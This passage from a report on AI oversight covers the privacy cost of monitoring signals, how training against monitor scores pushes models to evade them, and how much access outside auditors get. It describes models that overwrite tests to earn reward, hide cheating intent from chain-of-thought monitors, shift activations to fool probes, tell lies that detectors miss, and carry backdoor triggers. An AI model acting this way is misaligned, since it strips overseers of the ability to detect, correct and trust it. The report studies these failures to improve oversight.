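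Even a single number can be sensitive if it describes a person. A company could train a probe to estimate a user's age or gender as easily as to detect a cyberattack, and a score for "seeking help with a crime" could harm someone the probe wrongly flagged. Privacy therefore depends on what a company's probes measure as well as how much it stores.

*RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a signal even further removed from the text. The signal comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The researchers counted how much work the graphics processor did for each sub-network while the model read a prompt. A detector using only these counts had an AUROC above 91% on kinds of harmful requests it had not been trained on. The attacks they tried could not reliably recover full prompts from the counts, but some general attributes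 of the text still leaked.

Input attributions offer little of this protection. A reviewer can't interpret a score of 5.5 for a passage without seeing the passage, so anyone who uses attributions to investigate an alarm will usually need the text too.

### People who never used the system

Unlike users, the people they write about have not chosen to type anything into an AI system. One of the texts Dong and colleagues reconstructed was a user's account of a family dispute, with details about a former boyfriend, a husband and a stepdaughter. The reconstruction garbled some words but left the story clear.

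Agents collect much more of this material. An agent that searches an inbox receives messages from everyone who has written to its user. The billing agent may open refund records to find out why a test fails, and the tool's output then puts customers' names and payments into the transcript. A tool log can hold the same records, and even a log without file contents may contain a revealing file name or email address.

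A snapshot of the environment can expose more people than any other signal. If the billing agent changes one refund, a full copy of the database includes every customer's data, while a record of the change includes only one customer's. That record would usually be enough to check what the agent altered, but not which other customers' records it read.

Using an outside monitoring service can expose confidential information to another party. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma et al., 2026) gives the example of an office agent that is allowed to read internal prices but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge whether an email is allowed, the service needs the user's instructions, the recipient, the message and the source of its figures. The service therefore learns the confidential prices and the customer's identity even if it blocks the email.

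### What data-protection law asks

Under Article 5 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not then use it in ways incompatible with them. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) now adds that this rule applies whether the data came from the person concerned "or otherwise", which matters for customers and correspondents whose details reach a log through somebody else.

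A company that keeps tool logs to detect misbehaving agents would therefore need to reconsider before using them to rank its employees. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* says organisations must also tell people the purpose when they collect their data. This is easy to do when a user opens an account, but much harder when an agent happens to read a stranger's email.

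The law also limits how much an organisation may collect. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Principles of Data Protection* that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. Measuring how much each signal improves detection is therefore relevant to the law as well as to engineering. An operator will struggle to justify keeping a database snapshot if the monitor catches the same sessions without it, but the case for keeping a log is much stronger if it reveals sabotage that the transcript can't.

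The same regulator says organisations must keep the storage period to a strict minimum. According to the University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles*, they must also protect the data against unauthorised access and be able to demonstrate compliance. These requirements suggest that each signal a monitor sees should have a written reason, a deletion date and a short list of people who may open it.

Whether these duties cover activations is less settled. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that they should, because anyone who stores activations is in effect storing the user's words. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner said in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data, but that opinion concerned traces of training data in the weights, not activations from a live conversation. The researchers' argument is persuasive when a company holds both the activations and the means to turn them back into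 text, but weaker for a single score.

### Monitoring without keeping conversations

Many businesses buy AI services on the condition that the developer keeps none of their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes terms under which the company discards prompts and responses once it has processed a request, and its staff can't review them. However, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review and reporting. Its existing safety checks for these customers examine each interaction separately.

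Separate checks can miss an attack that someone spreads over many sessions. Suppose 100 users in a million are attackers, and each of an attacker's sessions looks only 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless user. After one such session, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 0.015%. If the evidence from each session is independent, 20 sessions give a combined likelihood ratio of

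1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325,

which raises the chance to about 25%. If the attacker spreads the sessions evenly over 60 days and the operator deletes everything after 30, the monitor sees only ten at a time. The chance then never rises above about 0.6%.

An operator could keep a running total of the scores for each account and discard the text. This would catch the attacker in the example, but not one who used a new account for every session. It would also miss any pattern that nobody had thought to score. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* cites patterns spread over time and across accounts as reasons for the 30-day retention rule that the company introduced with its Fable 5 model.

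In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have chosen opposite policies. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it expected its data-logging rule to be unpopular with customers but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

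Anthropic has since moved towards a similar arrangement. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of activity. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversation. The system entered public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Both designs still require somebody to retain the data, but they change who holds it and who can read it.

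### What each safeguard costs in detection

| Safeguard | How it limits exposure | What the monitor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Live scoring | The operator keeps a score but no text or activations | Any chance to check an alarm against the session or run a new probe later |
| Short retention | Old conversations can't leak | Slow attacks, and evidence of incidents that come to light late |
| Redaction | Reviewers don't see names or account numbers | Evidence that depends on who someone is |
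| Random sampling | Reviewers never open most sessions | With a 5% sample, 95% of bad sessions that no other check flags |
| Sealed environment | Software reads the data, but the developer's staff can't | The developer's own judgement of whether an alarm is real |

Short retention also limits the damage from a security failure. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which one misconfigured server exposed hundreds of millions of messages that users had sent to AI assistants. A company that had deleted its older messages would have exposed fewer.

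How much evidence redaction removes depends on how the operator does it. In the quotation example, replacing every name with "[customer]" would hide whether the agent had emailed the right customer, but giving each name its own code, such as "customer 17", would preserve that evidence. Redacting a transcript doesn't change the activations that the model computed from the original text, so the operator would also have to delete those or protect them as carefully as the unredacted transcript.

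A sealed environment, also called confidential computing, uses hardware to stop even the machine's owner from reading the data being processed. Outsiders can check which software is running inside. Automated monitors inside can read whole conversations, so in principle they lose no accuracy. But a developer that sees only an alarm's category and severity can't tell whether it is real, and at the 1% false positive rate in the earlier example, more than 99 in 100 alarms were false. Customers can investigate and share the conversation if they want to appeal. Relying on customers works well when a thief has stolen a customer's password, but less well when the people reviewing the alarm are responsible for the misuse. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems such systems still have to solve.

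Luo and colleagues' SealCall uses encryption to hide tool calls and their context from an outside monitoring service. Software under the user's control turns a proposed call and its context into a vector and encrypts it. The service compares the encrypted vector with encrypted examples of unsafe calls, but can't read the vector or the result. The user's software decrypts the result and decides whether to allow the call.

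On 1,252 tool calls, SealCall had an average F1 of 84% for detecting unsafe calls. Encryption did not change any of the decisions the researchers checked, and each encrypted comparison took about 0.18 seconds in a typical setup. Reducing the session to a vector weakens detection, because the service can only compare that vector with known examples. A language model that could read the whole session might notice a kind of misconduct missing from those examples, but it would also see the customer's name and the confidential prices.

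## How models adapt when a monitor's signal affects training

A monitor that only raises alarms leaves the monitored model unchanged. But a developer can use the monitor's suspicion score in training, by giving suspicious sessions a lower reward. The model may then stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave in ways that get a lower suspicion score.

### When hiding costs less than stopping

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the attempts that earned it higher rewards. If *R* is the reward for the task, *m* is the monitor's score and *k* is the strength of the penalty, the total is

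*R* − *k* × *m*.

Suppose a model is training on coding tasks like the billing repair, and passing the tests earns 10 points. The model can honestly fix 60% of the programs, so honest work earns 6 points on average. Openly changing the tests always earns 10. A less visible way of cheating works 90% of the time, so it earns 9 on average.

| Behaviour | *R* | *m* | Total, *k* = 0 | Total, *k* = 6 | Total, *k* = 40 |
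|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 0.1 | 6 | 5.4 | 2 |
| Open cheating | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 4.6 | −26 |
| Less visible cheating | 9 | 0.2 | 9 | 7.8 | 1 |

The model gets the most reward by cheating openly when there is no penalty. With a penalty of 6, it does better by changing what the monitor sees, because this reduces task reward by only 1 point, while giving up cheating reduces it by 4.

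This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If a group contains one attempt of each kind and *k* is 6, the average reward is 5.9. Training then makes the less visible cheating more likely and the other two behaviours, including honest work, less likely.

A penalty above 30 would make honest work the best choice. But if the less visible cheating scored 0.1, the same as honest work, it would stay 3 points ahead at any penalty. The developer could instead change *R* by using easier tasks. If the model could honestly solve 90% of them, honest work would earn 9 − 0.6 = 8.4 and beat both kinds of cheating at a penalty of 6.

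### Penalties on reasoning and on outputs

In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, it learned to hide its intent. Much of the cheating continued, and the chain of thought became less useful as evidence of it.

Penalising only what the model finally produces can also fail. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, without a chain of thought. In their main setting, the model could earn a reward for a coding task by overwriting the tests. They penalised it whenever a monitor detected this. The monitor was a probe in some runs and a language-model judge in others. With either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

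High accuracy before training did not prevent this. The researchers also simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and erred at random. These suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the model had no pattern of mistakes to learn. With the simulated 90% monitor, cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem.

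A real monitor tends to make the same mistake on similar cases. If it misses 10% of cheating attempts and those attempts have something in common, training can make that kind of attempt more frequent. The detection rate then falls even though the monitor hasn't changed.

Wong and colleagues found that interventions that gave the model more information about the monitor's judgements suppressed cheating more strongly, but models evaded them more often. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before scoring an attempt helped one judge and made another worse.

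Models also cheated less when the problems were easier, with or without a monitor. The researchers used these findings to improve monitoring for a medical chat task and a biography-writing task. Some of the resulting interventions kept reward hacking at the level seen before training.

### Training with a lie detector

A developer might use a lie detector to help people label training data rather than to penalise the model directly. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), from FAR.AI, tested this. It assumed that ordinary reviewers prefer a lie they have not noticed to an unwelcome truth, while careful and more expensive reviewers recognise lies. The detector, a linear probe, was used to choose which responses the careful reviewers checked.

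They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a true and a false answer to the same question. In one, a company's finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app that recently recommended unsuitable content to children. The detector learned from 5% of the examples. The simulated reviewers then compared the answers in the rest, using these values:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
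| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

A reviewer would choose a missed lie over the truth about 73% of the time. If the detector catches a share *D* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of

2(1 − *D*) − *D* = 2 − 3*D*.

This exceeds the reward for telling the truth only if *D* is below one third. A detector that catches 57% of lies should therefore be good enough, since random lies would earn only 0.29.

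In the experiment, a model trained with GRPO and that detector lied in 93% of its responses. It had learned to tell lies that the detector missed, so the average reward for a random lie no longer mattered. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the same method produced a model that lied in 8% of responses. Deception rose abruptly, to above 85%, once the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%.

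The training method also affected how often the model lied. GRPO has the model write new responses and rewards the successful ones, so the model can discover lies that go undetected. DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs and explores much less. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, DPO produced a model that lied in 15% of responses.

The third condition is how far training lets the model move from its starting point. GRPO includes a penalty for this:

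total = *R* − *β* × *D*_KL,

where *D*_KL measures how much the model's responses now differ from those of a reference model and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a low *β* led to undetected lies in around 90% of responses, and raising it pushed deception towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, *β* made much less difference.

The deceptive models still showed some signs of lying. Many of their responses scored below the alarm threshold but well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more lies but also flagged more honest answers.

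These conditions may be harder to meet with the largest models. Cundy and Gleave note that lie detectors tend to become more accurate as models grow, but larger models may also learn from fewer missed lies. Developers of reasoning models have also been using lower values of *β*, which would weaken the protection.

### How directly training acts on each signal

A model's weights determine the text it writes, so training acts directly on its messages and chain of thought. If some wording lowers the monitor's score without lowering the task reward, training favours that wording.

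The weights also determine the activations, but how strongly training pushes the activations to change depends on where the developer uses the probe's score. A reward is one number for a whole attempt and doesn't indicate which activations should change. If the developer puts the score into the loss function instead, training calculates how each weight affects the score and can change the activations much more directly. Wong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' activations shifted to evade a probe when it was part of the loss or supplied most of the reward.

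Training also changes input attributions whenever it changes how much an output depends on a passage. No published study seems to have tested training a model to lower its attribution scores, but the scores could fall without the behavior improving. If the billing agent learned to change tests in every project, its changes would no longer depend much on the comment that first prompted them.

Independent tool logs and environment state are harder to distort through training, because the model can't alter a recorded command by describing it differently. To lower the monitor's score, it must act differently, interfere with the recorder or do something the recorder doesn't cover. A reward based on these records favours a real change in behaviour if the records are secure and cover the relevant actions. But if a language model interprets the log, the model being trained can learn to exploit the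 interpreter's mistakes.

Environment state can also affect *R* directly. In the coding example, software could compare the tests before and after each attempt and give no reward if the model had changed them. The model would then gain nothing from that form of cheating, whether or not the monitor noticed it.

### Whether activations are harder to game

FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that models are less likely to evade probes than text monitors during ordinary reinforcement learning. A model relies on its internal representations, so suppressing one may make it less capable. Typical training also puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. The team reports surprisingly little adaptation to probes in its own experiments.

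*Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to reward a model for statements that its activations suggested it believed. The model's hallucinations, or made-up claims, fell by 58%. The probe that judged the trained model's corrections was about as accurate when using that model's activations as when using the original model's, which suggests that training had not made the probe less reliable.

Wong and colleagues found the opposite in their coding tasks. They gave the same text to the original model and the trained one and compared the probe's scores:

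drift = score(trained model) − score(original model).

If the original model's activations score 0.7 and the trained model's score 0.4, the drift is −0.3. The text is identical, so the drop must come from a change inside the model.

At first the model cheated in ways that the probe already scored too low, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become common. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this shift, even though the probe was not part of the loss function. A developer who tested only the finished model would see both effects together and might not realise that the probe's original mistakes came first.

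A second probe, trained on examples from three earlier runs of the same task, prevented reward hacking from taking over. Repeating those three runs with the probe in place produced no drift. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the average drift was −0.32. The behaviour looked good in these runs, but the probe had become less sensitive to reward hacking.

The model learned to evade both probes and text monitors, so the study doesn't show that probes are easier to game. It does show that activations can change under ordinary rewards, at least in a small model that writes no reasoning. FAR.AI's first argument may apply better to elaborate deception, where a model has to keep track of both the truth and a false story, than to overwriting a test.

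A developer can prevent this kind of drift by having the probe read a frozen copy of the original model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) does this when training a model to generate tasks. The copy's activations depend only on the text, so the model in training can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. However, the developer has to keep and run a second model.

Running a probe on a frozen copy of the original model doesn't stop the model being trained from finding text that the probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave measured detection using the original model's activations, and their deceptive models still evaded the detector. The copy also lacks any goals or beliefs that the model has acquired since training began, so the probe could miss false statements about them, which text monitors are least able to catch.

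### The dispute over training on internal signals

One side of the dispute would use internal signals only to detect misbehaviour, because a penalty in training leaves the model with a reason to misbehave whenever the detector will miss it. If training spoils the detector, the developer also can't tell from a low score whether the model is honest or the detector no longer works. Wong and colleagues add that a shift in activations could break other interpretability tools without obviously changing the model's responses.

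Supporters of training with a lie detector point out that training without one can also teach dishonesty. In Cundy and Gleave's set-up, reviewers without a detector would usually prefer the lie. Training with a good detector, under the right conditions, produced a much more honest model than those reviewers would have rewarded.

Internal signals can also be cheap. The probe in *Features as Rewards* cost about a hundredth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the same behaviour, so developers could check far more responses, including kinds that take people a long time to assess. The study's argument depends on the probe's scores matching the truth, and its researchers found that they did for hallucinations.

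In one FAR.AI publication, Cundy and Gleave say it generally seems unwise to train against monitoring measures, although they expect developers to do so to save money. In the other, FAR.AI's deception team hopes that detectors robust enough to use in training could help make models honest, but says research has not reached that point.

The case for training on internal signals is strongest when the developer can check the result in another way. For example, comparing a model's factual claims with reliable sources can show whether training against a probe has reduced hallucinations or only made the probe miss them. A hidden goal may leave no comparable evidence. If a probe is one of the few ways to detect such a goal, using its output as a reward risks losing information that the developer can't replace.

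### OpenAI's rule and the pressure that remains

OpenAI has a rule against feeding individual monitor results into a model's rewards. Staff can still stop or investigate an agent after an alarm, but the alarm doesn't lower the session's reward. The company also aims to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, because grading them could teach models to hide their intent, as happened in the March 2025 experiment.

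Developers can break such a rule by accident. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought, investigated, and concluded that the effects were unlikely to have been substantial. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judges that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

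Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT) more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental. Later models could partly inherit the problem if they learn from the affected models' reasoning. The paper also notes that preserving readable reasoning had not been a top priority for Anthropic, because the claims in its risk report did not rely much on it.

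A model's reasoning can become less informative even without direct training pressure on it. OpenAI believes GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor because of its greater capability, not because of training on the chain of thought. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's system card, argues that the decline in monitorability was too large for capability alone to explain. It suggests that pretraining text may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning, which would let a model learn about monitors without being rewarded for evading them.

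According to the system card, as quoted in the same commentary, OpenAI is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability "without incentivizing obfuscation". Bakker and Anwar's method, which rewards informative reasoning without using a monitor, is one attempt at this.

When developers use a monitor to choose between models, they can also favor models whose misbehavior it misses. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model. Two behave well, seven misbehave visibly and one misbehaves in a way the monitor misses. The company rejects every version the monitor flags and picks one of the remaining three at random. Its chance of choosing a badly behaved model falls from 80% to 33%, but if it chooses one, the monitor will not detect the problem.

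Using a monitor to choose among finished models usually puts much weaker pressure on them than using it to set rewards. Wong and colleagues' coding runs had 400 training steps with 256 responses in each, so a monitor could affect up to 102,400 rewards. Choosing one of eight finished models conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the monitor. But companies make many such choices, and if engineers keep changing the training data and retraining until the alarms stop, they may eventually select for models that the monitor can't read.

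### Held-out monitors

A held-out monitor is one that the developer doesn't use to set rewards or choose between models. Cundy and Gleave recommend adding one to check whether a model has adapted to the detector used in labelling.

Suppose two monitors each flag 20% of test sessions, and the developer uses only the first in training. If the first then flags 2% and the second 3%, the model probably misbehaves less. If the first flags 2% but the second still flags 18%, the model has probably learned to evade the first. The developer should use the same tasks and thresholds before and after training, since easier tasks could also reduce alarms.

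Comparing two monitors is less informative if they share weaknesses. Two probes that read the same layer may both fail when the model's activations shift, and the same false explanation may mislead two language models. A held-out check of tool logs or environment state would give better evidence about a monitor that reads text or activations, because the same change in the model is less likely to make both fail.

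A held-out monitor can also become less reliable with repeated use. Each time a developer adjusts training to improve the monitor's results, those results influence which model the company releases. The developer can slow this by using the monitor only at a few fixed points, keeping its individual results from the engineers who design the training, and replacing it from time to time.

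## What outside auditors can be given access to

A developer can say that it keeps some monitors out of training, but outsiders cannot verify this. An outside auditor could build a monitor that the developer has never seen and run it on the developer's models. The auditor would need access to the signals the monitor uses, most of which are on the developer's machines.

### What each level of access lets an auditor check

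*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels, each adding to the one before.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought or with safety filters switched off | Abilities and misconduct that appear in the text | Faults that none of its prompts trigger |
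| Grey-box | Output probabilities, some activations, and the option to train the model further on its own data | How likely a rare answer is, and whether further training brings out a hidden ability | Anything that depends on internals the developer withholds |
| White-box | All activations and gradients, with the option to change them | Whether changing an activation changes the model's behaviour | How the developer trained the model, and where and how it monitors it |

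Even access to output probabilities can save an auditor a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box auditor would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer's software returns the probability of a chosen answer, the auditor can measure the risk of that answer in a single run. But the auditor has to think of the answer first, and the model might express the same idea in many other ways.

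An auditor with white-box access still lacks much of what it needs to judge a monitor, so Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model as a separate kind of access. This information includes training data, the deployed system's tools and permissions, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. At the lowest level of disclosure, an auditor might learn only that the developer has a chain-of-thought monitor. At a higher level, it would learn the monitor's threshold and measured accuracy, and could estimate what share of alarms are real. At the highest level, it could run its own sessions through the monitor.

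Charnock and colleagues combine levels of access and information into three packages. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for minor updates and low-risk models, and grey-box access and substantial information for significantly more capable models. They would reserve white-box access and comprehensive information mainly for step changes in ability and for cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

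Auditors with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, according to Charnock and colleagues. A longer audit takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release, and the model may change before the audit ends.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

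An audit can rate high on one scale and low on the other. For example, an auditor might have access to every activation from a model, but only the developer's assurance that it is the model customers use.

### Whether auditors need a model's internals

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, rely on several parts of that argument, including the point that no auditor can try more than a tiny share of possible inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts, so an audit's findings depend heavily on which prompts the auditor chooses.

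Black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. If a billing agent cheated only when a file contained a certain phrase, an auditor who never used the phrase would see an honest agent. With white-box access, the auditor can also use gradients to look for inputs that cause the behaviour, alter activations directly, or train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

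An auditing game cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives this argument some support. A team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. But the successful team had both, so this comparison alone can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

Critics can reply that current white-box tools often add little. In AuditBench, the most successful tools used only text, and Parrack and colleagues found only weak gains from deception probes.

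The reply is a stronger reason to expect little from activations today than to withhold them from auditors. An auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test, and may have better tools next year. But tools that used activations sometimes misled AuditBench's investigator, so an auditor with little time may do better to start with text.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

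Goyal and colleagues tested how far other resources can make up for limited access. They varied three things:

- access *ℓ*, from the model's output alone to its output probabilities and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output
- data *n*, the number of queries or transcripts
- compute *p*, the number of parameters in the auditor's probe, which is a small neural network trained for the audit.

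For every combination, they trained probes of several designs and recorded the best score:

*P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*) = best score among the designs tested.

Combinations of access and query count that have the same score lie on the same level curve. For example, if 1,000 queries without access to the model's internals scored as well as 100 queries with it, an auditor could give up that access in return for 900 more queries.

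The table shows what each resource added in three kinds of audit. The first measures error, where lower is better, and the other two measure AUROC.

| Audit | Models tested | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 |
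| Detecting substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rose by about 19 points in all | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Detecting lies | 4 language models | The first visible hidden layer added 13 points, and each further layer 1 point or less | Added 17 points without hidden layers and 6 with them | Added at most 3.5 points with the most data |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

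gap = |average for group A − average for group B|.

An auditor can calculate the difference in a model's approval rates between two groups from its outputs alone, so the main problem is having too few outputs. If the model approves about half of each group and the auditor divides *n* queries equally between them, the typical sampling error is 1/√*n*, which is 0.10 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000. Seeing the model's internals does little to reduce this error.

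In the second audit, a dishonest developer receives a query but returns the model's answer to a different input. The researchers chose substitute inputs that reversed the model's yes-or-no answer without noticeably changing its confidence. A probe given only the answer did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Output scores and hidden layers helped because they carry traces of the input the model actually processed. The layer nearest the input added 5 points even when the probe already had access to all the later layers.

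In detecting lies, a probe that had one hidden layer and 100 transcripts reached an AUROC of 92%, compared with 90% for a probe that had no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. A probe that had one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 98%. Full access helped more on Mistral, where it added 21 points to the 78% reached with the reply text alone, than on Gemma, where it added 8 points to 91%.

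These results probably exaggerate what activations add to a good text monitor. The probe received a compressed count of the text's tokens, rather than reading the text as a language model would. Many of the lies were false answers to simple factual questions, which a knowledgeable language model might have recognised. The models lied because their system prompts told them to, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have partly detected that instruction.

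The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were missing from their training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 99% to 67%. On one kind, in which a model chose a wrong answer because the question seemed dangerous, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More transcripts usually made this problem slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the original lies.

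The method assumes researchers already know the right answers and can give the probe every level of access, so they have to run it in a laboratory before a real audit. The scores could understate what is possible, because another design might do better with the same resources. They are also optimistic, because the main charts show the best of 64 runs at each combination, selected on the test data, and an auditor on a real case couldn't make that selection.

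The study measures compute only by the size of the probe, so it doesn't show how much an auditor would gain from running more investigating agents, which was the main expense in METR's work on the July incident. The study's practical lesson is that an auditor should first decide what to check. For example, a fairness audit may need thousands of queries but no access to the model's internals, while a check for a known type of lie may need access to only one hidden layer.

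### What auditors receive in practice

Outside auditors have often had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI has since tested the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and with its safeguards off. Switching off safeguards lets testers see what a model can do unfiltered, without giving them its weights.

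The American government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has worked through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which has raised doubts about the centre's independence.

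A government can still pressure developers without an audit law. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the United States effectively took two Anthropic models off the market through export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before making them available. The government also worked with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6. Outsiders don't know how deeply officials can examine a model, because the White House shares its evaluation framework only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

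METR has received information about companies that a model's outputs could not provide. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, it read internal materials, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. For a 2026 review, it saw five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also drew on tests of models that developers had shared.

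*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers and had access to OpenAI's codebase, its monitors' prompts and settings, and internal documents. This kind of access is well suited to determining which sessions a monitor covers, because coverage depends more on code and settings than on activations.

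Some developers have since promised to place outsiders inside the company for longer. Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the "employee level" access chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's offer.

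### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that an auditor could steal a model or help someone else to. Even raw output scores can reveal part of its design. A model typically calculates its scores for the next token as

*z* = *U* × *h*,

where *h* is its final activation vector and *U* is a fixed table of weights. If *h* has 8,192 numbers, at most 8,192 of the score vectors can be independent, even if each one covers 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects enough of them can therefore count the independent ones and work out the length of *h*. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help an attacker recover much more, possibly including weights.

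An auditor's list of prompts that defeat a safety filter would also help an attacker, and a dishonest auditor could use a version of the model without safeguards to commit a crime. Attackers can target auditors too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

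Customer confidentiality limits which sessions an auditor can examine. Even if the developer removes the text, the activations can often reveal what it said. A developer can avoid much of this problem by giving the auditor sessions from its own staff or from artificial tasks. But customer traffic may look quite different from these sessions, so the auditor learns less about the false alarms it would cause.

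Audits also take people and money. The developer needs staff to set up secure accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each audit and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford investigations that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a small university group offered the same access probably can't.

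The need for the developer's consent may be the hardest obstacle to remove. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that hoping to be invited back or hired by the company can influence an evaluator's findings. The paper criticizes AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent evaluations, and argues that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

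Payment creates a similar problem. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

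These rules weaken an auditor's incentive to report favourable findings, but the developer can still decline to renew an agreement. An auditor with several funders and a legal right of access would have less to lose from an unwelcome report.

### Proving that the audited system is the one in use

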